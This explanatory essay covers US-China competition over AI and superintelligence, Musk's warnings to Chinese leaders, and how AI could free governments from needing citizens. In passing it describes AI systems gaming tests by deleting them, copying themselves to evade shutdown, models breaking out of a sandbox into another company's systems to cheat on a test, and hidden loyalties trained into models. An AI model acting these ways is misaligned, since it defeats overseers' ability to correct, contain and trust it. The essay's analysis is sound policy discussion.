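# US-China competition over AI and whose interests a superintelligence would serve

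## What are the United States and China competing to build?

American and Chinese companies make nearly all of the most capable systems in artificial intelligence (AI), the technology behind chatbots, image generators and programs that write other programs. Both governments see AI as a source of wealth, military strength and influence abroad. American politicians and company heads often call this rivalry a race, but they disagree about the goal. Some say it is a larger share of the world market for AI products, and others say it is superintelligence, which nobody has built yet and which would be far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

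### The basic terms

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or "weights", which a computer adjusts repeatedly until the model performs well on its training data. This takes compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, which engineers measure in chips or individual arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at full speed. Compute matters to the rivalry because more of it has tended to produce better models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes this pattern as dominant for at least a decade. The pattern is also why the US government restricts the sale of advanced chips to China.

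A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is now far behind the most capable models. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model this way in January 2025, and people around the world downloaded it. OpenAI kept GPT-4 on servers under its control, so it could withdraw the model, whereas DeepSeek cannot recall the copies of R1 that people have already downloaded.

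Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. A single system that could replace a firm's accountant, lawyer and programmers, without being designed separately for each job, would qualify. Rendall and colleagues use a higher standard, the performance of the most competent humans. Forecasts depend on the standard used, and a few researchers hold that AGI has already arrived. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 experts estimated a 50% chance that AI could outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecast dates have since moved much closer, and many people now expect AGI within a decade.

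Superintelligence, also written ASI, is well beyond AGI. An AGI might make an excellent officer on a general's planning staff, while a superintelligence would plan better than the whole staff and also do better medical research than the country's laboratories. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

How quickly AGI might lead to superintelligence depends largely on whether AI can speed up its own development. An intelligence explosion is the very rapid progress that would follow if AI systems built ever better successors. Suppose one generation of AI takes twelve months to build the next, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. The generations would take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and any number of them would fit within two years. If improvements instead get harder to find as fast as AI gets better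 at finding them, every generation takes twelve months and progress is steady. Much of the debate is about which case is closer to the truth. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this feedback are arguably already visible in the work that AI coding agents do for AI companies. They also cite David Thorstad and Tom Reed for what may be the strongest counterarguments, and they grant that even a brilliant idea has to get through procurement and production before it changes an economy.

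Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. If a programmer asks an AI agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests, it has followed the literal request but not done what the programmer intended. This is a small alignment failure that the programmer can correct. Loss of control means that no person or institution can correct or stop an AI system. For example, a system might copy itself onto thousands of machines in several countries, so that switching off the original would not stop the copies.

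### What each government hopes to gain

In January 2025, President Donald Trump issued an order making it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and named economic competitiveness and national security among the reasons (Federal Register, 2025). A December 2025 order describes the country as being in a race with adversaries (govinfo). The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 goes further, with the stated goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*).

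None of these phrases commits the government to building a superintelligence. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional body, came closer in 2024, when it recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a development plan for AI in 2017. The plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, described AI as a new engine of economic growth and called for its use in national defence. But Rendall and colleagues judge that Beijing does not yet appear determined to be first to superintelligence.

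Both countries' most obvious hope is economic. AI that can do skilled work cheaply would raise output, and whoever sells it would collect revenue from everyone else. The military hopes range from faster intelligence analysis to capabilities that would upset the nuclear balance. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts worry advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defence. Either would weaken the enemy's ability to strike back. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, arguing that countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them.

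The United States and China are competing to supply other countries with AI, and so gain influence over them. The US State Department runs Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the AI supply chain, and the White House promotes the export of American systems. Chinese companies give away open-weight models that a business or ministry anywhere can run without an American firm's permission. In 2023, China's leader, Xi Jinping, launched a Global AI Governance Initiative that promised developing countries a larger voice. Beijing accuses Washington of seeking a monopoly in AI by cutting China off from the best chips, according to ABC News' *China and the US are competing for AI dominance* (2026).

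### The main actors

Private companies do most of the building on the American side. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google makes Gemini. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, also train frontier models, and Nvidia designs the chips that most of the industry depends on.

White House science adviser Michael Kratsios speaks for the administration on AI policy, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has handled the talks with Beijing. In October 2026, Trump added a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Bessent and Vice President JD Vance among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The government and the companies are close but do not always want the same thing. For example, Trump has played down calls from American technology leaders to slow development for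 safety.

In China, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are young companies known abroad for their open-weight models; Moonshot's are called Kimi. Alibaba, the online retail and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models. Huawei, the telecommunications manufacturer, designs the Ascend chips, which China hopes will replace Nvidia's. The leadership of the Chinese Communist Party, with Xi as general secretary, has authority over these companies. Vice Premier He Lifeng has been Bessent's counterpart in the talks.

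### How superintelligence reached the summit agenda

Superintelligence was for most of its history a subject for philosophers and science fiction, but in autumn 2026 it became harder to treat it as only that. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The problem, which had been open for roughly 90 years, is whether the equations for the motion of fluids can break down. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company credits the proof to an internal system and supplies a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The system ran as 10,000 AI agents and took 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026).

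Then, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof takes up 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers within a day, and it passed.

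These results show AI succeeding where the best specialists had failed for generations, but they do not show superintelligence, which would have to do the same in nearly every field. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a machine can test each attempt and reject the bad ones, which no machine can do for a diplomat's or a general's decisions. Still, the claim that AI can only recombine what people already know is much harder to defend now than it was in 2025.

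Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September, about two weeks after the Navier–Stokes proof and eight weeks before the Riemann proof. Before the meeting, Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the talks could cover AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological misuse, major failures of AI models and loss of human control. According to Sun, China itself is paying more attention to the risk of losing control of AI, and it would be a mistake to attribute the whole safety debate to geopolitics. The two governments agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

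### What the US government means by "SI"

"Super Intelligence" is the US government's new name for artificial intelligence. Trump had complained since July 2025 that the word "artificial" made the technology seem fake, and at the United Nations on 22 September 2026 he announced that American documents would use "Super Intelligence" instead. A week later he signed an executive order making the change, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of an "era of Super Intelligence". According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), six technology executives also signed the order, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

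Under the order, SI means whatever US law already defines as AI, which is a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives set by humans. Spam filters and programs that recommend films fit that definition. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order does not change existing statutes, regulations or contracts. The order also gave Kratsios 60 days to draft a new legal definition to propose to Congress.

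SI covers every AI system in use, however modest, but none of those systems is a superintelligence in the technical sense. The industry usually writes the technical term as one word, while the administration writes its term as two capitalized words, which helps somewhat to distinguish them in writing but not in speech.

The confusion already has practical effects. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found federal web pages that use "SI" and "AI" side by side. In the same week of December, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning the hypothetical kind. Under the order's definition, that ban would also cover spam filters. Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for frontier models at or near superintelligence. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep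 using "artificial intelligence".

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, China agreed at the September summit to call AI "super intelligence" as well. The "super intelligence" dialogue is therefore about AI in general. Superintelligence may come up, but the dialogue's name is not evidence that either side has agreed to negotiate about it.

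### Who leads, whom the system obeys, and whether it obeys anyone

Trump said in the autumn of 2026, in remarks that Hendrix quotes, that "whoever wins Super Intelligence wins." He added that there would probably be no second place. The slogan combines three separate questions: which country is ahead, whom its most powerful system obeys, and whether that system obeys anyone.

Which country is ahead is a matter of comparing models, chips and users. The United States leads, and China has been narrowing the gap.

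Which country builds a superintelligence first does not determine whom the system obeys. An American superintelligence might take orders from the executives of the company that built it, from the president, or from officials who answer to Congress and the courts. A Chinese one might answer to its developer, to the party leadership as a body, or to Xi alone. These outcomes would be very different for people in either country. If a small group had sole control, it could use the system against its own citizens, who would then have little reason to welcome their country's lead.

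Whether the system obeys anyone depends on alignment and control, not directly on the developer's nationality. Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer at Meta, one of the companies in the race, wrote that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people in every field. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could replace the present anarchy among states with a hierarchy that it heads. But if the system escapes human control, the system itself might sit at the top, and its developer's nationality would hardly matter.

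People who argue about AI and China often answer one of these questions with evidence about another. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay that called for AI development to slow down, which addresses the danger of losing control. It also urged the United States to keep looking for ways to limit Chinese AI, which concerns who leads and whom the leading system would obey. China's foreign ministry dismissed his warnings about China as "fearmongering". A reader can accept either half of the essay and reject the other. Someone might also think a Chinese lead would be a disaster and still believe that an American system built in haste would escape its makers' control. In 2023 Elon Musk raised the possibility of a system that no government controls with China's leaders.

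## What did Elon Musk warn China's leaders about?

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, visited Beijing in May 2023. By his own account, he told officials there that a superintelligence could take power away from the Communist Party. A separate worry about China and AI is that the government could use a superintelligence against its critics at home or against Taiwan.

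Musk has said much less in public about the first worry. Both worries came up in a live conversation that July, which NTD reported. Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman, said he feared the Chinese Communist Party would use AI to perfect a surveillance state, and Musk responded by talking about what AI might do to the party.

### The record from 2017 to 2024

In September 2017, shortly after Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, Musk wrote on Twitter that competition between countries for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. He added that an AI system, rather than a national leader, might start the war if it judged a pre-emptive strike the most likely way to win.

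MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk's quiet, untweeted China trip* (2023) describes the visit during which Musk gave his warning. He landed in Beijing on 30 May 2023 and spent 44 hours in China. He met the foreign minister, Qin Gang, on the first day and the ministers of commerce and technology on the second. Reuters also reported a meeting with Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, the party's sixth-ranking official, which neither Musk nor the government announced. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting with Qin, *Qin Gang Meets with Chief Executive Officer of Tesla Elon Musk* (2023), covers electric cars, trade and Musk's opposition to cutting supply chains, but does not mention AI.

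Musk first described the AI talks on 5 June, in a live audio conversation on Twitter with Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who was then seeking the Democratic presidential nomination. Musk said he had told China's leaders that a "digital super intelligence" developed there would be "a risk to the sovereignty of the Chinese government". According to The Malaysian Insight's *Musk says China detailed plans to regulate AI* (2023), he thought the officials "took that concern to heart", and he understood that China would regulate AI.

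The conversation with Gallagher and Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, followed on 12 July. Musk said the warning had resonated. "No government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence," he said, as quoted in NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China*. He described China as "on team humanity" and willing to work on international rules. Gallagher replied that the party was on "team genocidal communism".

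Musk's account of his talks in China grew a little as he repeated it. In June he spoke only of "some very productive discussions". In September he told US senators in a closed session that he had raised superintelligence with senior Chinese officials, according to a person in the room who spoke to Edgerton (2023), in *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword*. In November he appeared in London with Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, who had invited China to a summit on AI safety. Musk said there that AI safety had been "the main discussion in the leadership of China" during his visit, as quoted in IoT World Today's *Elon Musk Calls AI Force for Good at AI Safety Summit*. He also told Sunak that the summit would be "pointless" without China, which could otherwise "jump into the lead", according to The Irish Times' *AI will render all jobs obsolete, Elon Musk tells AI safety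 summit* (2023).

Max Tegmark gave a more dramatic account in late 2024. Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 open letter, signed by Musk, calling for a pause in advanced AI development. In a CNBC interview carried in Newsio's *China's AI balancing act*, Tegmark recalls Musk telling him about a high-level meeting in China. Musk had warned there that if someone built AGI, a superintelligence would end up ruling China instead of the party. According to Tegmark, the officials reacted very strongly, some had never considered the idea, and China issued its first AI regulations less than a month later.

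### How much rests on Musk's word

There is good evidence for the trip and for most of the meetings. Musk is the only source for what he said about AI and how the officials reacted. Tegmark was repeating what Musk had told him, and the senators also heard the story from Musk, so none of them can independently confirm it. CNBC could not get an immediate comment from China's foreign ministry.

Musk probably did give the warning. The official account doesn't mention AI, but that is only weak evidence against him, because it summarises one meeting in a few paragraphs and a talk about superintelligence would fit better with the technology minister or with Ding. Musk also told the core of the story within a week of leaving, and it would have been odd to invent it while Tesla depended on Beijing's goodwill. It is much less certain that the warning "resonated", since officials hosting a major foreign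 investor have every reason to appear to agree.

The evidence does not support Tegmark's link between the meeting and the regulations. China published its rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) on 13 July, according to Butts in *Elon Musk says China is ‘on team humanity’*. That was six weeks after Musk left, and a draft had been public since April, before his visit. He might have influenced the final wording, but there is no evidence that he did.

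Some other evidence supports Musk's claim that China was interested in cooperation. Tangermann writes in *Elon Musk Warns Chinese Leaders That AI Could Take Over the Country* that a foreign ministry spokesperson "more or less confirmed" it. China also attended Sunak's summit. But fear of a superintelligence is only one of many reasons a government might want to take part in such discussions.

### The argument from self-preservation

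Musk's warning would matter even if every official had ignored it, because it contains an argument about China's interests. Spelled out, with a premise that Tegmark supplies, it runs as follows:

1. The party wants above all to keep its monopoly on power.
2. A superintelligence that the party could not control would end that monopoly.
3. Nobody knows how to control a superintelligence.
4. So the party has a selfish reason to regulate AI, and to stop Chinese companies from building a superintelligence.

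Tegmark concludes from this that the United States does not need to persuade China to hold back, because China would have the same incentive if the United States did not exist. His argument is appealing because it requires no goodwill between the two governments. He hopes that each will first restrain its own companies for its own protection, and that both will then press the rest of the world to join a moratorium so that North Korea, for example, does not build AGI either.

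Few people dispute the first premise, and Gallagher's fears depend on it. But a party that prizes its power may want AI for that reason. Gallagher expected it to pursue "total techno totalitarian control" (The Washington Times, 2023), and a ruler with obedient machines would depend less on police and officials who might refuse an order. So the motive that gives the party reason to avoid uncontrollable AI also gives it reason to build AI it can control.

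The second premise is true almost by definition, but in the Kennedy conversation Musk was speaking of a superintelligence developed in China. One that escaped from a laboratory in California could also unseat the party, and one that stayed under American control might let the US government do so. Chinese restraint would not protect the party from either. Even if Tegmark is right about a world without the United States, the party still has to plan for American development of superintelligence.

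As a prediction of what China will do, the argument is weakest at its third premise, because China's leaders may not believe that a superintelligence is impossible to control. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told CNBC that she would not count on fear for party rule to limit China's AI, since people had wrongly said the same about the internet. She expects China to try to dominate AGI while restricting what the technology may do at home. On this view, a Chinese leader could accept everything Musk said and conclude that China must build an obedient superintelligence before another country or company builds one that nobody can control.

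The internet is an imperfect precedent for superintelligence. Censors could fix their mistakes one at a time because websites don't plan ways to evade censorship, but a superintelligence might. Still, officials who managed to control the internet, which was supposed to bring them down, will probably expect to control superintelligence too.

Regulating AI is also different from refusing to build a superintelligence. The rules that Musk took as a sign of concern required a security assessment before a product's release and output that reflected "core socialist values". These rules govern what a chatbot tells the public, but they would not stop a laboratory from training a far more powerful system for the state. The party already controlled what people could read long before Musk arrived.

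Gallagher also doubted that the warning would slow China's leaders down, even if they took it seriously, and he did not trust them to keep an agreement. "In what other international framework have they been a constructive actor?" he asked. Edgerton reports that Gallagher also cited the threat to Taiwan and the use of technology to control the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. This is a serious objection to relying on Beijing's promises, but it has less force against an argument from selfishness. A selfish party would keep to a limit that protected it, provided it believed the Americans were doing the same.

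Musk said that no government wants a superintelligence to unseat it. An uncontrolled system would take power from the American government as well as the Chinese one. American officials have heard this warning often, but American companies are still building AI. The officials may doubt the danger, or they may think a Chinese lead would be worse. Chinese officials can reason the same way about an American lead. So can Musk, who announced his own AI company, xAI, on the day he spoke to the congressmen. He told them he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic.

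The self-preservation argument therefore makes a better case for a limit on both countries than for expecting China to stop alone.

### Musk's position in 2026

By August 2025, Musk was naming Chinese companies as xAI's main competition, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI challenge* (2025). In July 2026, he told The Economist there was a "good chance" that Chinese companies would lead in AI at some point (*The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, 2026).

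Musk said Chinese companies were doing very well with relatively little compute. He thought Moonshot's new Kimi K3 model was getting close to Anthropic's Fable, which he still considered the smartest, and he inferred that the Chinese might well be ahead if they had much more compute. In his account, AI is limited by whichever is scarcer, chips or electricity, and outside China that is electricity. He said China already generates more electricity than the United States, Europe and India combined, and guessed that it would reach four times the American total, but that it is short of chips because of US export controls.

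Musk does not expect that shortage to last. China lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. Musk thinks China is "closer than most people realize" to making its own. He also opposed a ban on American companies using Chinese models such as Kimi K3. Washington could pass such a law, he said, but people everywhere else would keep using the models, and China could still take the lead.

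When his interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes, suggested that an authoritarian regime far ahead in AI would be alarming, Musk replied that the US government had no authority over China or the rest of the world. He did not say what such a regime might do with its lead, so he left Gallagher's part of the 2023 exchange unanswered.

Musk had become more pessimistic about humans keeping control of AI, though he sounded more cheerful about it. He thought AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and that people were unlikely to be in charge in ten years, any more than chimpanzees are now. When Minton Beddoes asked whether he still saw a 10% to 20% chance of killer robots ending humanity, he talked about the heat death of the universe and said his philosophy was to "enjoy the ride".

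Musk proposed that the leading AI companies, including the Chinese ones, talk every few weeks about safety and security. Before releasing a much more capable model, a company would let its rivals test it online for a week or two, without giving them the model itself. If the rivals found a danger that the developer would not deal with, they would alert the American or Chinese government, which could restrict the release.

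Rivals have a motive to find faults in each other's models, and often the skill, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them. A Chinese company that reported an American model to Beijing might also show its government what such a model could be used for. A larger problem is that the checks would begin only when a model was nearly ready for release. In the same week, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in order to cheat on an internal test. Musk had recorded his interview before that disclosure (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). A review just before release would come too late to prevent that kind of accident, and it would not cover a system that a government kept for its own use.

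### What Musk stands to gain

Tesla gives Musk a strong reason to stay on good terms with Beijing. In 2019 Tesla opened China's first wholly foreign-owned car factory. The Shanghai plant made more than half of the Teslas sold worldwide in 2022, and China was the company's second-largest market, according to MIT Technology Review. His other companies are less welcome. China blocks Twitter, now called X, and its military researchers have studied how to counter Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Musk admitted to the congressmen that he had "some vested interests in China", which is a reason for caution about his assurance that its government was on humanity's team.

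Musk has competing interests in AI. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* notes that he holds more than 80% of the voting shares in SpaceX, which owns xAI. SpaceX plans to put data centres in orbit because electricity is scarce on the ground, so his remarks about China's power supply also promote the company's plans. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists Musk's view that China wins without such projects as one of the interview's main points. The joint reviews would also benefit Musk by giving xAI an early look at models from Anthropic, which he called the leader in AI.

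Musk's opposition to banning Chinese models is harder to explain by self-interest. A ban would remove some of the competition for Grok, xAI's chatbot, much as the 100% US tariff on Chinese electric cars protects Tesla. However, opposing a ban doesn't hurt his standing in Beijing.

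## How could superintelligence free a government from needing its people?

If a government had a superintelligence that followed its orders, it would not face the loss of control that Musk warned Beijing about, but Gallagher's fear would still apply, to Washington as much as to Beijing. Governments tolerate a lot from their citizens because they need their money and work, and a government that got both from machines could stop doing so.

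### What people can refuse

Even dictators need a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and those supporters can abandon them (MacAskill and Moorhouse, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, 2025). Rulers also need taxpayers, soldiers and people to tell them what is going on. In 1989, for example, the East German secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million.

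All of these people can refuse. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. In January 2021 Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, turned down President Trump's request to "find" enough votes to reverse the state's election result. Refusal does not always work. When General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, the party jailed him, but it still had to find other commanders, who carried out the order.

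AI could take this power away in the following steps:

1. A government depends on people to raise money, enforce its orders and keep it informed.
2. It therefore has to pay, persuade or frighten enough of them, and it avoids orders that too many would refuse.
3. AI systems and robots become able to do these jobs as well as people, and more cheaply.
4. The government replaces the people, or keeps them on knowing that it could replace them.
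5. A refusal now costs the government little, so it has less reason to avoid such orders.

The fourth step could happen while most soldiers were still human. If machines could take over from any unit that disobeyed, a general would lose most of the leverage that comes from being able to refuse orders.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments' dependence on their citizens has shaped states more than people realise. Voting is the visible way citizens steer a government, but rulers who needed skilled workers and willing soldiers also had a reason to build schools and extend political rights, whatever they thought of democracy. The paper suggests that this pressure may matter more than elections do, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a state without it.

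### Selectorate theory

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors, sets out selectorate theory, which offers a way to quantify the argument. The selectorate is everyone with some formal say in choosing the ruler. The winning coalition is the part of it whose support the ruler needs to stay in office. A ruler can spend money on private goods for the coalition, such as cash and government jobs, or on public goods that benefit everyone, such as roads and honest courts.

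Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend on a coalition's support. If the coalition has 1,000 members, each can have $1 million, and bribery works very well. If it has 20 million members, each gets only $50, so the ruler will probably win more support by building roads, which makes for better government even if the ruler is no kinder.

The size of the coalition relative to the selectorate also matters. If a million people are eligible for those 1,000 places, a supporter who defects to a challenger has perhaps a one in 1,000 chance of a place in the next coalition. Most supporters therefore stay loyal even if the ruler pays them much less than $1 million.

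AI that replaced soldiers and officials would shrink the winning coalition, in the extreme case to the few people who control the system. The theory then predicts more private goods and fewer public ones. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024), which builds formal models on the theory, predicts that autocrats replace some repression with concessions to the supporters they cannot do without. A general whose drones take orders directly from the ruler is no longer essential, so the ruler has less reason to offer him concessions.

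So generals and ministers have a reason to resist, and at the start they have the means, because the army still exists when someone orders its replacement. I expect their resistance to slow the replacement in both countries, but it may not stop it, because each purchase of drones or software can be sensible by itself. Kulveit and colleagues expect rivalry between states to speed up the process, since a country that keeps people in its defence and administration risks falling behind one that doesn't. The Pentagon and China's generals can each cite the other's automated forces to justify their own.

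### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already get much of their money, usually from oil, without taxing their people's work. Political scientists call these rentier states. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) use them to predict the effects of AI. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people produce taxes or profits and can affect who holds power. The "intelligence curse" is their term for the loss of the incentive to invest in people once AI produces the wealth.

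Oil states vary more in how they treat their people than the word "curse" suggests. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 a head from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had one autocrat for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's president and his entourage kept the money, and infant mortality there was still 109 per thousand in 2010. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI output before governments lose interest in their citizens, is therefore wrong to list Oman among countries where most people live in abject poverty.

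Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats rulers believe they face. Oman's Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south of the country, so he had good reason to buy popular support. This makes the comparison with AI more worrying, because a ruler with an automated security force could put down such a rebellion without buying that support. Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse because AI could replace soldiers, while oil can only pay for them, and because a country can't run out of AI as it can run out of oil.

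Norway is the best case among oil-rich countries. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each resident, and it is a stable democracy. But it was already a democracy with an honest civil service when it found the oil. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already quite democratic did not. If AI wealth works the same way, the institutions a country has when the wealth arrives will strongly affect whether it stays democratic.

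### An illustration from the US budget

The federal accounts show roughly how much the US government depends on people's work. The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast.

The U.S. federal government collected $4,485 billion from October 2025 to July 2026, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026). Individual income taxes supplied 53% of this and social insurance contributions, which are mostly payroll taxes on wages, supplied 34%, for a combined 87%. Corporation tax supplied less than 7%.

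Income tax also falls on dividends, capital gains and business income. Assume that wages account for 70% of the revenue, that they fall to a tenth of their present level, that the tax on them falls in proportion, and that nothing else changes.

| Source of revenue | Ten months of fiscal 2026 ($ billion) | With wages at a tenth ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax on wages (assumed 70%) | 1,658 | 166 |
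| Income tax on other income | 711 | 711 |
| Social insurance contributions | 1,523 | 152 |
| Corporation tax | 293 | 293 |
| Customs duties and other | 301 | 301 |
| Total (parts may not add up because of rounding) | 4,485 | 1,623 |

The government would keep 36% of its revenue, which is less than the $1,735 billion it spent on defence and debt interest alone in the same months. This assumes that wages account for 70% of income tax, which is a guess. If they accounted for only half, the government would keep 46% of its revenue, and if they accounted for all of it, 22%. Borrowing is a poor way to fill the gap because the deficit for the full year was already $1.99 trillion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026).

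If AI did the work, much of the money that employers now pay in wages would become profit, which the government could tax. To replace the lost taxes on wages with corporation tax alone, it would have to collect nearly eleven times as much corporation tax as it does now, and that tax would then supply 70% of federal revenue. By comparison, Drago and Laine put Saudi Arabia's dependence on oil at 75%. An American government in that position would have to worry a great deal about a few AI companies and much less about whether schools produced skilled workers.

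Drago and Laine suggest watching for this shift in the sources of revenue as a sign that the intelligence curse has begun. It hasn't begun in the United States by that test. CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026) found that income and payroll tax receipts rose in the first eight months of the fiscal year while corporate tax receipts fell. The test is crude because changes in tax law also affect these figures.

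China's government relies less on personal income tax than the US government does, and more on taxes on sales and company profits. A collapse in wages would hurt its revenue less directly, though sales taxes would bring in less because people who earned nothing would buy less.

### How the main accounts differ

In Drago and Laine's account, nobody has to intend the outcome. Companies replace staff to save money, and governments cater to whoever supplies their revenue. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar are concerned instead with people who mean to seize power. A coup today needs many people to take part and many more to stand aside. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, discussed in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), they argue that AI could reduce the number needed to a handful, or to one.

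This might happen in several ways. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company, or an employee with enough access, could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which might pass it on to the later models it helped to build. A small group could also have sole use of systems much better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design or hacking. I find the hidden loyalty most disturbing because a government could unknowingly buy such a model and install it throughout its armed forces.

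Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process in which the rulers may lose power too. Politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and eventually what the existing law is. Officials cannot follow the systems' reasoning, so they use other AI systems to check it. Crime and petty corruption might fall and public services might improve, so few people would see a reason to stop. Elections could continue but have less and less effect. In the end the state might serve its own survival and treat people, including its nominal leaders, as a nuisance to manage.

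These accounts disagree about what would help. Better control over who can instruct an AI system helps defend against a coup, but it doesn't help workers nobody needs to hire. Drago and Laine want technology that keeps people economically useful and gives them AI of their own. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough.

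I find the coup account the easiest to defend because it assumes the least about the economy. A plotter needs AI that can replace or outwit the people who would stop him, even if everyone else keeps their jobs. The intelligence curse depends on how closely AI resembles oil, and oil states have turned out very differently from one another. Gradual disempowerment is hard to test because its early stages would look much like good government.

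### Whom the system obeys

Alignment does not determine whose intentions an AI system follows. Suppose voters, or the rest of a ruling party's leadership, lawfully remove a leader. The removed leader then orders the country's military AI to arrest the successor.

| The system is loyal to | What it does | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One leader | It arrests the successor. | Nobody else can overrule the leader. |
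| The state's institutions | It refuses, if those institutions recognise the successor. | The people who run the institutions can turn it on everyone else. |
| The law | It refuses, because the arrest is illegal. | A ruler who controls the legislature or the courts can change what the law is. |
| No one | It does whatever serves its own goals. | The leader and the successor may both lose power to it. |

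In 2025 the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors argued for the third possibility under the name "law-following AI", meaning AI agents that refuse to break the law even when the person they work for tells them to. They were especially concerned about agents that do the government's work. Human officials can go to prison for following illegal orders, which gives them one reason to refuse. An AI agent doesn't fear prison, so its developers would have to give it some other reason.

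Rendall and colleagues expect states and leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. If they are right, the first two rows of the table are the most likely results of successful alignment, and the fourth is the most likely result of failure. Someone would have to insist on law-following AI before a ruler had a system that let them ignore the demand.

### The argument in both countries

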